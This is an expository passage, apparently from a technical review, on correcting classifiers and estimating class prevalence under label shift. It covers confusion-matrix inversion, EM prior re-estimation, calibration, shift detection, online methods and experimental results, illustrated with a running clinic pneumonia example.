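The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which the developers measure on labelled cases from the old distribution. The left-hand sides come from running the classifier on the new, unlabelled cases. This gives k equations for the k unknown proportions q(j), and inverting the matrix solves them. Dividing each q(j) by the old prior for class j gives the class weight used in prior correction.

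The "black box" in the name means that the method uses only the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't matter how many pixels an image has or how accurate the classifier's probabilities are. The method works even if the classifier is usually wrong. If a programming error swapped the two labels, sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.10 and the classifier would flag 86% of the clinic's patients, but the formula would still give (0.86 − 0.90) / (−0.80), or 5%.

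The developers have to measure the matrix on cases that were not used to train the classifier. Lipton and colleagues split their labelled data, training the classifier on one half and measuring its errors on the other. If the developers of the clinic's classifier measured its errors on its training cases, they might find a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The formula would then turn the 14% into 10%.

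### Re-estimating the prior in rounds

Saerens and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) writes that these two approaches still dominate label shift estimation, and proposes a third.

If the new patients had already been diagnosed, the best estimate of the prevalence would be the share who are ill. Without diagnoses, the procedure counts each patient as a fraction of a case, equal to the patient's probability of being ill. That probability depends on the prevalence, so the procedure starts from a guess at the prevalence, computes the probabilities, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities when part of the data, here the labels, is missing.

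Write πₛ(y) for the estimated share of class y after s rounds, and x₁ to x_N for the new cases. The first line starts from the old class prior:

π₀(y) = p(y)

The second line applies prior correction to every case, as if the current estimate were the truth:

qₛ(y|xᵢ) = [πₛ(y)/p(y)] p(y|xᵢ) / Σₖ [πₛ(k)/p(k)] p(k|xᵢ)

The third line averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate:

πₛ₊₁(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ qₛ(y|xᵢ)

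The procedure then returns to the second line and stops when the estimate no longer changes. For the clinic, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Prevalence assumed | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 70.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 56.0% | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
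| 5 | 7.6% | 42.6% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 34.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The first round only averages the old scores. Each later round removes more of the old prior's influence, and the estimate approaches 5%. At that value, a flagged patient has a 32.1% chance of being ill and an unflagged patient has a 0.6% chance. Averaged over all patients, these probabilities give 5%, so another round leaves the estimate unchanged.

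Each round raises the likelihood, meaning the probability of the new inputs given the assumed class proportions, until it reaches a maximum. As in prior correction, the classifier's probabilities are enough to find this maximum without knowing p(x|y), because the unknown factor is the same whatever proportions are assumed. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

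Stopping too early is a more practical danger. Each late round closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap between the clinic's estimate and the value it converges to. With a weaker classifier, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, each late round closes less than 1% of the gap, and the estimate after five rounds is still 42%, which mostly reflects the old prior.

### What the probabilities add, and what they risk

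For a classifier with only two possible scores, EM and the confusion-matrix formula give the same prevalence estimate unless the formula gives an impossible value. If by chance only 8% of a sample were flagged, less than the false-alarm rate, the formula would give a prevalence of −2.5%, whereas the EM estimate would approach zero without becoming negative.

When the classifier gives finer scores, EM can use information that is lost by counting flags. Suppose the classifier gives strong and weak flags. Among ill patients, 60% get a strong flag and 30% a weak one, while among healthy patients, 1% get a strong flag and 9% a weak one. Sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90, but a strong flag is much better evidence of illness than a weak one. With 1,000 patients, an estimate that uses this difference has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for one that only counts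 flags. The clinic would need almost twice as many patients to get the same precision by counting. Garg and colleagues show that the confusion-matrix method is roughly maximum likelihood applied to a coarsened classifier, and they give the coarsening as the general explanation for its larger errors.

EM treats the classifier's probabilities as correct, so miscalibration can distort its estimate. If the clinic's classifier were overconfident and reported 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.90 and 0.10, EM would estimate a prevalence of 10%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 5%, because it ignores the scores and uses error rates that the developers measured. Garg and colleagues analyze a two-score classifier like this one and find that EM's error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. They also prove that EM converges to the right answer as the data grow if the classifier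 is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. The scores need not equal the true posteriors. The clinic's two-score classifier is crude, but it is calibrated on its training distribution, and EM finds the right prevalence with it.

### When only one answer fits

Neither method can work unless the new inputs fit only one set of class proportions. Lipton and colleagues state three conditions for their method.

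Estimates of prevalence assume that error rates measured on the old cases still apply to the new ones. Label shift guarantees this, but Igiraneza and colleagues point out that it is enough for the distribution of scores within each class to stay fixed. A new scanner may change every pixel of every image, but the estimate remains valid as long as ill patients still receive the same mix of scores as before, and healthy patients do too. The yes-or-no formula requires even less, only that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

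Every class among the new cases must also occur in the training data. If 10% of the clinic's patients had a disease absent from the training data, and the classifier flagged half of them, the flagged share would rise to 18%. The formula would then put the prevalence of the original disease at 10% instead of 5%. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the share of a class missing from the training data along with the shares of the others. In simulations, its estimates were consistent, while those of an earlier method were biased. However, its method depends on an additional statistical model being correct.

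The last condition is that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this fails only if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The classifier then flags the same share of ill and healthy patients, so the number of flags doesn't depend on how many are ill. With more classes, the failure can be less obvious. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every case of flu and COVID-19, but labels half of all colds as flu and the other half as COVID-19. Its predictions differ across the three classes, but a clinic where every patient has a cold would produce the same mix of predictions as one with equal numbers of flu and COVID-19 patients. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's probabilities, which may separate classes that its predictions confuse, or merging some classes and estimating their combined share.

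None of these conditions will hold perfectly. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) proves bounds on the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, which EM computes, when some of the new cases come from no known class. The bound depends on how many such cases there are, not on what they look like. In the clinic, if 1% of the patients were of this kind and the classifier flagged them all, the estimate would rise from 5% to 6.1%. Lecestre also bounds the effect of errors in the classifier's probabilities, which gives a theoretical reason for the robustness found in earlier experiments. But with two classes and 10,000 cases, contamination is guaranteed to do no noticeable harm only if the number of contaminating cases is much smaller than about 17.

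### How weak classifiers magnify errors

Any error in the flagged share passes into the estimate multiplied by

1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic's classifier, this factor is 1.25. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for the flagged share and therefore 1.4 points for the estimated prevalence. For a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the factor is 5. The flagged share is then 41%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 7.8 points, which is too large to be useful for measuring a prevalence of 5%. With this classifier, the clinic would need about 32,000 patients to match the precision the better one gives with 1,000.

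Errors in the confusion matrix also bias the estimate. At low prevalence, errors in specificity matter much more than errors in sensitivity, because nearly everyone is healthy. If the true sensitivity is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the clinic's estimate falls only from 5% to 4.4%. If the true specificity is 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimate rises to 10.9%. Specificity varied by more than 0.05 between the four hospitals that Basar and colleagues studied.

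*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, in which 225 pregnant women took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and with these figures the formula lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the survey is compatible with both the uncorrected figure and a prevalence close to zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Testing more women in the survey would therefore hardly have reduced the standard error.

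Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated class weights for any number of classes. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of labelled cases behind the confusion matrix and the number of new cases both grow. It increases with the number of classes, the size of the shift, and the inverse square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being impossible to invert. This value is 0.4 for the stronger of the two classifiers above and 0.1 for the weaker, so the bound is 16 times as large for the weaker one.

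Even for a perfect classifier, the smallest singular value is only the share of the rarest class in the training data. The guarantee is therefore very poor for a model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues conclude that developers who can choose their training cases should take equal numbers from each class and correct the proportions afterwards.

The bound is more useful for comparisons like these than for calculating an error. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 new cases, the constants in the proof make the bound on the error in the clinic's estimated weights larger than the shift itself, although the likely error is a small fraction of the shift.

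### Ranges instead of single estimates

A team that needs a range for each class weight can use the method in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026). It puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and around the share of new cases that receives each prediction, then keeps every set of class weights compatible with all the intervals. These constraints are linear inequalities, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the lowest and highest possible weight for each class.

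For the clinic, knowing every entry and every share to within one percentage point still leaves a prevalence anywhere from 1.25% to 8.75%. Li and colleagues prove that their ranges are never wider than those of an earlier method, which carried the intervals through each step of solving the equations. Their ranges are also valid at the stated confidence level for samples of any size, provided that label shift holds exactly.

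Igiraneza and colleagues use a Bayesian method that sorts the scores into bins and treats three things as unknown: the share of ill people in each bin, the share of healthy people in each bin, and the prevalence. Labelled cases supply most of the information about the first two, and the new cases supply the rest. The method finds the range of prevalences that fits both sets of data, so the interval is wider when there are few labelled cases. It also distinguishes the prevalence among the new cases, which a hospital needs to plan beds for its current patients, from the prevalence in the population they came from, which a health ministry needs.

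### Noticing a shift without labels

Correcting for a shift that has not happened adds noise to good probabilities, so Saerens and colleagues suggest testing for one first. Their test compares the likelihood of the new inputs under the estimated proportions with their likelihood under the old ones. If the proportions have not changed, twice the logarithm of this ratio follows, in large samples, a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. For two classes, a value above 3.84 occurs by chance only 5% of the time. If the classifier flags 3 of the clinic's first 20 patients instead of the 10 expected from its training data, the value is already 10.8.

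Small shifts are much harder to detect. If the prevalence rises from 5% to 6%, the share of patients the clinic flags rises from 14.0% to 14.8%, and a test needs about 15,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the weaker classifier, it would need nearly half a million.

Lipton and colleagues use a simpler test. They prove that, under their three conditions, the predicted classes keep the same frequencies if and only if the true classes do. They therefore need only a standard two-sample test to compare the classifier's predictions on old and new cases, which is far easier than comparing images.

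The "if and only if" depends on the label shift assumption. Without that assumption, a change in the flagged share shows that the inputs have changed, but not how. Suppose the clinic's flagged share rises from 14% to 18%. The disease may have become twice as common, or the prevalence may still be 5% while a new scanner has lowered the specificity to about 0.86. The clinic should prepare for more patients in the first case and call the manufacturer in the second. The flagged share can also stay at 14% while the prevalence doubles, if the specificity improves to about 0.94.

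The yes-or-no formula has one equation and one unknown, so some prevalence will nearly always fit, whichever of these explanations is true. Finer scores can reveal when no prevalence fits. With strong and weak flags, a prevalence of 10% would produce 6.9% strong flags and 11.1% weak ones, while a scanner that only caused extra weak flags would produce about 4% and 14%. Lipton and colleagues describe a general check of this kind, which weights the old labelled cases by the estimated class weights and compares the resulting distribution of inputs with the new one. Under label shift the two should match, apart from sampling error.

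Even a perfect match does not prove label shift. If a different infection starts to cause the same shadows on X-rays as pneumonia, the new images will look the same as in a pneumonia outbreak. The clinic cannot tell the two apart from the images alone and needs some diagnoses as well.

### Checking a correction as diagnoses arrive

Diagnoses usually come in slowly, and a team that repeats an ordinary test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, offers a test that a team can check after every case. The team first fixes a correction using expert knowledge or separate data. For each new diagnosis, it divides the corrected model's probability for the actual outcome by the original model's, and it keeps a running product of these ratios.

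If the original model's probabilities are right, each ratio is 1 on average, and the chance that the running product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it. Suppose the clinic wants to confirm its correction from 50% to 5%. Under the original model, a flagged patient has a 10% chance of being healthy, compared with 68% under the corrected model. Each flagged patient who turns out to be healthy multiplies the product by 6.8, so two of them raise it from 1 to 46. Patients who turn out to be ill lower it. If the correction is right, the product should pass 20 after about 15 diagnoses.

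Passing the threshold shows that the correction predicts better than the original model, but not that the correction is the right size. A correction to 10% would multiply the product by 5 for each healthy patient with a flag, so the same two patients would also take it past the threshold. Choi also notes that the 5% guarantee assumes the original model's probabilities are correct. If that model was miscalibrated from the start, the product can pass 20 without any change in class proportions.

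## Experiments that change only the class proportions

The formulas for correcting a classifier and estimating a new class prior need accurate probabilities or error rates, but a real model gives only approximations. Researchers have tested how much these approximations matter by changing only how many cases of each class a trained model receives.

### Making label shift true by construction

The experimenter starts with labelled cases that were not used to build the classifier, say 1,000 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,000 without. To imitate a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the experimenter keeps all the X-rays without it and randomly draws 111 of those with it. Because the draw depends only on the label, the distribution of X-rays within each class stays the same, apart from sampling noise. The experimenter also knows every label, and so can compare an estimated prevalence with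 the real one and test how well a correction would have worked with the true prior.

A single number describes the shift when there are two classes, but with ten the mix can change in many ways. Lipton and colleagues used three methods that later experiments adopted. Knock-out shift deletes part of one class from the training data. Tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share and divides the rest equally among the others. Dirichlet shift draws all the shares at random, and a smaller value of the parameter α tends to make them more uneven. In Zhang's sample draws for ten classes, the shares run from 5.8% to 13.0% with α = 10. With α = 0.1, four classes make up 98.7% of the cases and three have practically none.

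Lipton and colleagues drew their test cases with replacement, so the same image could appear several times. Zhang objects that an extreme shift then fills the test set with copies of a few images, and so draws without replacement. This makes the test set smaller whenever one class has to dominate.

### Early tests on small networks

Saerens and colleagues tested their EM procedure, which repeatedly re-estimates the class prior, on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes, each with its own normal distribution over 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class's share ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results.

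| True share | EM estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by EM | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

At a true share of 10%, the uncorrected network was barely more accurate than always choosing the common class, which would be right 90% of the time. The correction removed about a third of the network's errors. This brought it close to the best possible result, even though the estimated share of 14.7% was nearly 50% too high. An error of this size shifts the cut-off only a little, and few cases lie between the cut-offs for 10% and 14.7%.

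When the class proportions had not shifted, correcting for a shift lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Correcting only when the likelihood-ratio test detected a shift would have avoided this loss. At the 1% level, the test detected no shift in any of the ten runs at 50%, and it detected one in every run at every other share.

Saerens and colleagues conclude that EM estimates the prior clearly better than the confusion matrix, which gave an estimate of 18.1% when the true prior was 10%. This comparison probably understates how well the matrix method can do, because they measured the matrix on the network's own training cases, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new ones. A classifier that is right about 90% of the time on new cases would flag about 18% of such a test set, half of them wrongly, so the matrix correction seems to have had almost no effect. Even so, the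 two methods led to nearly the same accuracy.

They also weakened the network by cutting its training set from 1,000 cases to 100. The average gap between its probabilities and the true ones grew from 0.11 to 0.20, but the EM estimate of a 20% share only rose from 22.0% to 24.9%. The smaller training set lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while the choice between EM and the confusion matrix changed it by 0.3 points. Shrinking the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 had little effect on the estimates. These are averages over ten runs, so they show that small test sets cause little bias, but a single estimate from 100 cases may still be unreliable.

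In the last experiment, Saerens and colleagues used three public medical datasets. They trained networks on 50 cases of each class and removed cases of the rarer class from the test set until that class made up 20% of it.

| Dataset | EM estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by EM | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
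| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |

The breast cancer network gained little because it could already separate the classes well. The other two gained 8 or 9 points, but even with the true class proportions, neither reached the 80% accuracy of always answering "no disease". A model with accurate probabilities can't, on average, do worse than that constant answer once it has the right prior, so these two networks must have had poor probabilities to begin with, as one would expect after 100 training cases.

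### Ten classes of images

Lipton and colleagues extended the experiment to images, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Earlier methods had worked poorly on images because they compared the images directly.

The first experiment tested whether a network's predictions reveal a shift. Some of the fives were removed from a digit classifier's training and validation data but not from the test data, and its predictions on the validation and test data were compared. With no fives removed, the test raised false alarms only as often as its significance level allows. With half of them removed, it detected the shift more often than a standard test on the images themselves and nearly matched an ideal test that used the true labels. The test was more sensitive when the network had trained for five passes through the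 data rather than one.

Next, Lipton and colleagues estimated the class weights, the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. They compared their confusion-matrix method with an older one, kernel mean matching, which looks for the weights that make the old images resemble the new ones as a group. The computing time of kernel mean matching grows with the cube of the number of images, so they could run it on no more than about 8,000. The error of the confusion-matrix method also fell faster as the data grew.

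They corrected the classifier by retraining it, counting each example in proportion to its class's estimated weight, and this improved its predictions on shifted data. Later researchers have mostly avoided retraining because it takes a lot of computation and because, as Byrd and Lipton found in 2019, such weights affect deep networks less than expected. Zhang adds that the effect fades later in training. Prior correction avoids these problems because it changes only the model's outputs.

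In these experiments, the method did worse than the baseline on very small datasets because the labelled data had to be split between training the classifier and measuring its errors. Like Saerens and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues recommend testing for a shift before correcting for it. An unnecessary correction did little harm in the Saerens experiment, but the estimated weights are noisier when there are many classes and little data.

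### Calibration decides which estimator wins

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) compared Lipton and colleagues' method with the EM procedure on these images, which Lipton and colleagues had not done. Which method did better depended on how they first adjusted the network's probabilities.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit, the raw score for a class, by a single number T before converting the logits into probabilities. Developers choose T using held-out labelled cases. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. A probability of 0.50 stays the same for any T because the two logits are equal.

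Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, a network's average probability for a class still differed from that class's real share, even on new images from the unchanged distribution. If cats make up 10% of the images but the network gives them an average probability of 11%, EM will estimate that cats have become more common, because it has no labels with which to correct the error.

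Their solution keeps the temperature T and adds a constant to each class's logit, with both fitted on held-out cases from the old distribution. A more flexible version, vector scaling, also gives each class its own multiplier. The constants have the same form as a prior correction, but they remove a bias that the network had before any shift.

The table gives the error of the estimated class weights on CIFAR-10 under extreme shift (α = 0.1), with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 new images. Each value is a mean squared error in thousandths, taken as the median of 100 trials. The confusion-matrix method here is a later version that restrains extreme estimates.

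| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 0.91 |

An error of 7.95 thousandths means that the estimated share of a typical class is off by about 0.9 percentage points. Adding class constants reduces this to about 0.15 points. EM's squared error is therefore nine times that of the confusion matrix method without class constants, and a quarter of it with them. Calibration does not improve the confusion matrix method.

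The methods don't always rank in the same order. Under mild shift (α = 10), they performed similarly on CIFAR-10 even without calibration. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the confusion-matrix method did slightly better than calibrated EM when the shift was mild and data were plentiful.

Alexandari and colleagues also used photographs of retinas, which a model sorts into five grades of diabetic eye disease. In the original data, 73% of the images showed healthy retinas. The researchers raised this share to 90% in one experiment and lowered it to 50% in another, using 1,500 images each time.

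| Calibration before EM | Accuracy gain at 90% healthy | Accuracy gain at 50% healthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Temperature scaling | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |

So the constants roughly doubled the benefit of the correction, without any new labels from the shifted data.

A smaller choice, which value to give EM as the old prior, can also matter. A user can count the labels in the held-out data or average the model's probabilities over it. Alexandari and colleagues prove that only the average makes EM return the old prior when the class proportions haven't changed. In the cat example, EM will move away from 10%, the share of cat labels, on unshifted data, but it will stay at 11%, the model's average probability. They also found that counting labels could make EM harmful if the calibration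 had no class constants. But Zhang reports that counting worked better for estimating the class weights. The proof covers only unshifted data, so it doesn't show which choice is better under a shift.

### Better estimates, hardly more accuracy

Zhang's own method, from 2026, first estimates the new proportions by counting the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, applies prior correction to each using the counts so far, and adds the resulting label to the counts. A last pass over all the cases, with the final counts as the prior, gives the final estimate. Zhang sets the size of the first group using the classifier's lowest sensitivity for any class. If the classifier correctly identifies 80% of the images in its worst class, the first group is the most confident 80% of the cases.

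Because the method uses only the most likely class for each case, it can tolerate some errors in the probabilities that would distort EM's averages. Zhang tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 random Dirichlet shifts at each setting. The table shows the results for α = 0.1 and 2,500 labelled images, again as mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix | Incremental update |
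| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.06 | 5.27 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.53 | 5.03 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 3.16 | 4.66 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 0.89 | 4.07 | 0.78 |

Simply counting the predicted classes gave an error of 50.1. The new incremental method has a lower error than EM in every row and in most of the comparisons at other settings. Without class constants, the confusion matrix still has a lower error than both. Switching from EM to the incremental method lowers the error by 10% to 35%, whereas adding vector scaling to EM lowers it by 94%, so a team with limited time should work on calibration first.

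Better estimates did little to improve the classifications. At α = 0.1, correcting with any of the estimates raised accuracy slightly, but sensitivity averaged over the ten classes fell considerably. For milder shifts, the difference in accuracy was not significant. Zhang concludes that current ways of adapting a classifier to new proportions don't consistently improve it.

The fall in average sensitivity is mathematically expected, though. Prior correction minimises the total number of errors, partly by assigning cases to common classes when the evidence for a rare class is weak. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, correcting for a prevalence of 10% lowered average sensitivity over the two classes from 84% to 72%. Average sensitivity counts every class equally, however rare, and a classifier with accurate probabilities from balanced training data already maximises it. Someone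 who cares equally about all the classes therefore has no reason to apply prior correction to such a classifier.

### Proportions that keep changing

All these experiments give the estimator one batch of new cases with fixed proportions. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* notes that most methods need such a batch, but in many uses the cases arrive one at a time and the proportions keep changing. Lipton and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. Using a longer stretch of recent cases makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date.

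Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, credit Wu and colleagues with the first methods for this setting, in 2021. The experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier and a stream of 100,000 unlabeled images. The stream alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats, with each of the other nine classes at 5%. The table gives the average error rate for streams that switched every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images.

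| Method | Every 100 | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Best single correction, chosen in hindsight | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Average of all past estimates | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Average of the last 100 estimates | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Average of the last 1,000 estimates | 10.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Average of the last 10,000 estimates | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
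| Online gradient descent | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

A window of recent estimates works very well if it is much shorter than the time between switches, and badly if it is just as long. By the time the last 100 estimates all come from a stretch of dogs, the stream has changed to cats. The correction then pushes the classifier toward dogs, and the error rate is higher than with no correction. A clinic could easily make this mistake with a seasonal disease by choosing a window that lags half a cycle behind.

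Online gradient descent doesn't require a choice of window. After each image, it estimates the error rate from the prediction and the old confusion matrix, then changes the class weights slightly in the direction that should reduce that rate. It was never much worse than the best single correction, and on these regular switches it was hardly better.

The same methods then classified real computer-science papers, in order of submission, into 23 categories. The test set was the last quarter of the collection, about 58,000 papers. The uncorrected classifier had an error rate of 27.2%. Online gradient descent lowered it to 25.5% and averaging all past estimates lowered it to 25.6%, but averaging only the last 100 raised it to 30.1%. Here the proportions changed as researchers' interests did, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use. But the vocabulary within each field may also have changed,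 and the error rates don't separate the two effects.

Later work has mostly strengthened the guarantees. According to Hu and Barria, Bai and colleagues proved bounds for a new way of estimating the error without labels, and Baby and colleagues found a method with the best possible guarantee when class proportions keep changing. Hu and Barria contribute an EM procedure that updates the estimated class proportions after each case instead of after each pass through the whole batch. They tested it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, after training on data in which some classes were far rarer than others. Its estimates were up to 12% closer to the true proportions than those of earlier methods, by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of proportions. Their batch version, which can use all the cases at once, was up to 40% closer. They also show that faster adaptation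 makes the estimates less precise, the trade-off Lipton and colleagues described.

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to models not trained for the task. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning* (2026) corrects the predictions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. The method keeps a running EM estimate of the class proportions and needs no training. Its justification is that CLIP learned from such varied images that new inputs probably resemble something it has seen, which would leave label shift as the main problem. This assumption is plausible for everyday photographs but would be weaker for an unusual kind of medical scan.

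### Thirty medical imaging tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few familiar image collections. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ran the same design on 30 public medical tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs, endoscopy and microscopy. Each dataset had 1,200 to about 122,000 images and two to eight classes. For each task, they trained one network and set aside 30% of the images to represent a new clinic.

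The imbalance ratio, which is the share of the most common class divided by the share of the rarest, measures the size of each shift. The development test set was balanced, with a ratio of 1. In the simulated clinics, the ratio rose from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5. With two classes and a ratio of 10, the rarer class makes up about 9% of the cases.

Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling did not correct it, because it can make a model more or less confident but can't move probability from one class to another. In the two-class example, when the share of positives falls from 50% to 9%, a score of 0.50 should become 0.09, but temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50.

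Godau and colleagues therefore added a constant for each class, as Alexandari and colleagues had done, but when fitting the constants they weighted each held-out case by the ratio of its class's expected new share to its old share. The constants then remove the network's old bias and adapt it to the new prevalence in one step. Of the five options they tried, only this one kept the calibration error close to zero over the whole range. It requires an estimate of the new prevalence, for example from medical records, but no new labelled images.

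To judge decisions, they recommend a measure called expected cost:

expected cost = Σₖ q(k) Σⱼ cₖⱼ Rₖⱼ

Here q(k) is the share of class k in deployment, cₖⱼ is the cost of calling a case of class k a case of class j, and Rₖⱼ is how often the classifier does so. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the cost is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. At a prevalence of 5%, the expected cost is 0.05 × 0.10 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.145 per patient. At 20%, it is 0.28. A team can calculate both figures from error rates it already has, before seeing any cases from the new clinic.

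The experiments assigned a loss of 1 to every error and 0 to every correct answer, so expected loss equalled the error rate. On the 24 two-class tasks, recalibrating for the new class proportions reduced the error rate by 25% on average. Choosing a threshold on the development data could not replace recalibration, because the best threshold for balanced data was no longer the best when the proportions changed, whichever measure it was tuned for.

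The shift also made the developers' test results misleading. Without recalibration, F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, differed by up to 0.46 between the development data and the simulated clinic. A large part of such a difference can arise because F1 depends on class proportions. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data and 0.62 at an imbalance ratio of 10.

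Recalibration reduced the largest difference in F1 only to 0.35, and it increased the largest difference in accuracy from 0.18 to 0.41. The increase isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a recalibrated model names the common class more often, so its accuracy rises as that class's share grows. With two classes, a model that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time on balanced data and can be right 91% of the time at a ratio of 10 by always naming the common class, a difference of 0.41. Expected cost gave a reliable forecast once Godau and colleagues entered the new prevalences, and AUC and average sensitivity also stayed steady.

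They repeated the experiments with slightly wrong prevalences, since a real clinic would rarely know the exact figure, and the benefits remained. A longer study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again used 30 medical tasks and found that the prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from the images. A hospital would then not need an outside figure, provided the shift is a label shift.

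Few researchers take any of these steps. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers from January 2020 to early March 2023 that used at least one of their datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how scores were turned into decisions, which probably means the researchers chose the class with the highest score.

The simulated shifts were also smaller than some differences between hospitals. Going from balanced classes to a ratio of 10 divides the odds of the rarer class by 10, but the odds of pneumonia differ by a factor of about 43 between two of the hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied. Errors in the probabilities are more harmful when the shift is larger, so recalibration may not work as well for a shift of that size as it did at ratios up to 10.

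### What resampling cannot test

Because these experiments sample at random within each class, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same apart from noise. The experiments therefore can't show whether those measures would change in a new place. *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* trains a model to find risky firms in simulated data, then resamples the test set so that between 1% and 20% of the firms are positive. AUC stayed near 0.971 throughout. Precision among the top-scoring fifth of firms rose from 0.049 to 0.810, but at 1% prevalence even a perfect model could not exceed 0.05, since there are too few positives to fill the list. The paper warns that these results are not evidence that the model would work in another tax jurisdiction.

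A team can get much the same information without drawing samples. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* holds the measured sensitivity and specificity fixed and recalculates precision for every prevalence from 5% to 15%. A hospital can use the results to see what precision to expect if prevalence is the only difference. The developers do not intend the recalculation to replace tests on patients from other populations.

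Those patients may differ in ways that resampling rules out. When an experimenter draws 111 pneumonia X-rays at random, the mix of mild and severe cases, machines and patient ages stays the same. In a real outbreak, doctors may send milder cases for an X-ray, or a new strain may affect younger people. The specificity of the X-ray software that Basar and colleagues tested differed between hospitals, but resampling patients from any one hospital would have left it the same at every prevalence. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* applies the correction between real hospitals, which is a harder test because nobody controls what else changes.

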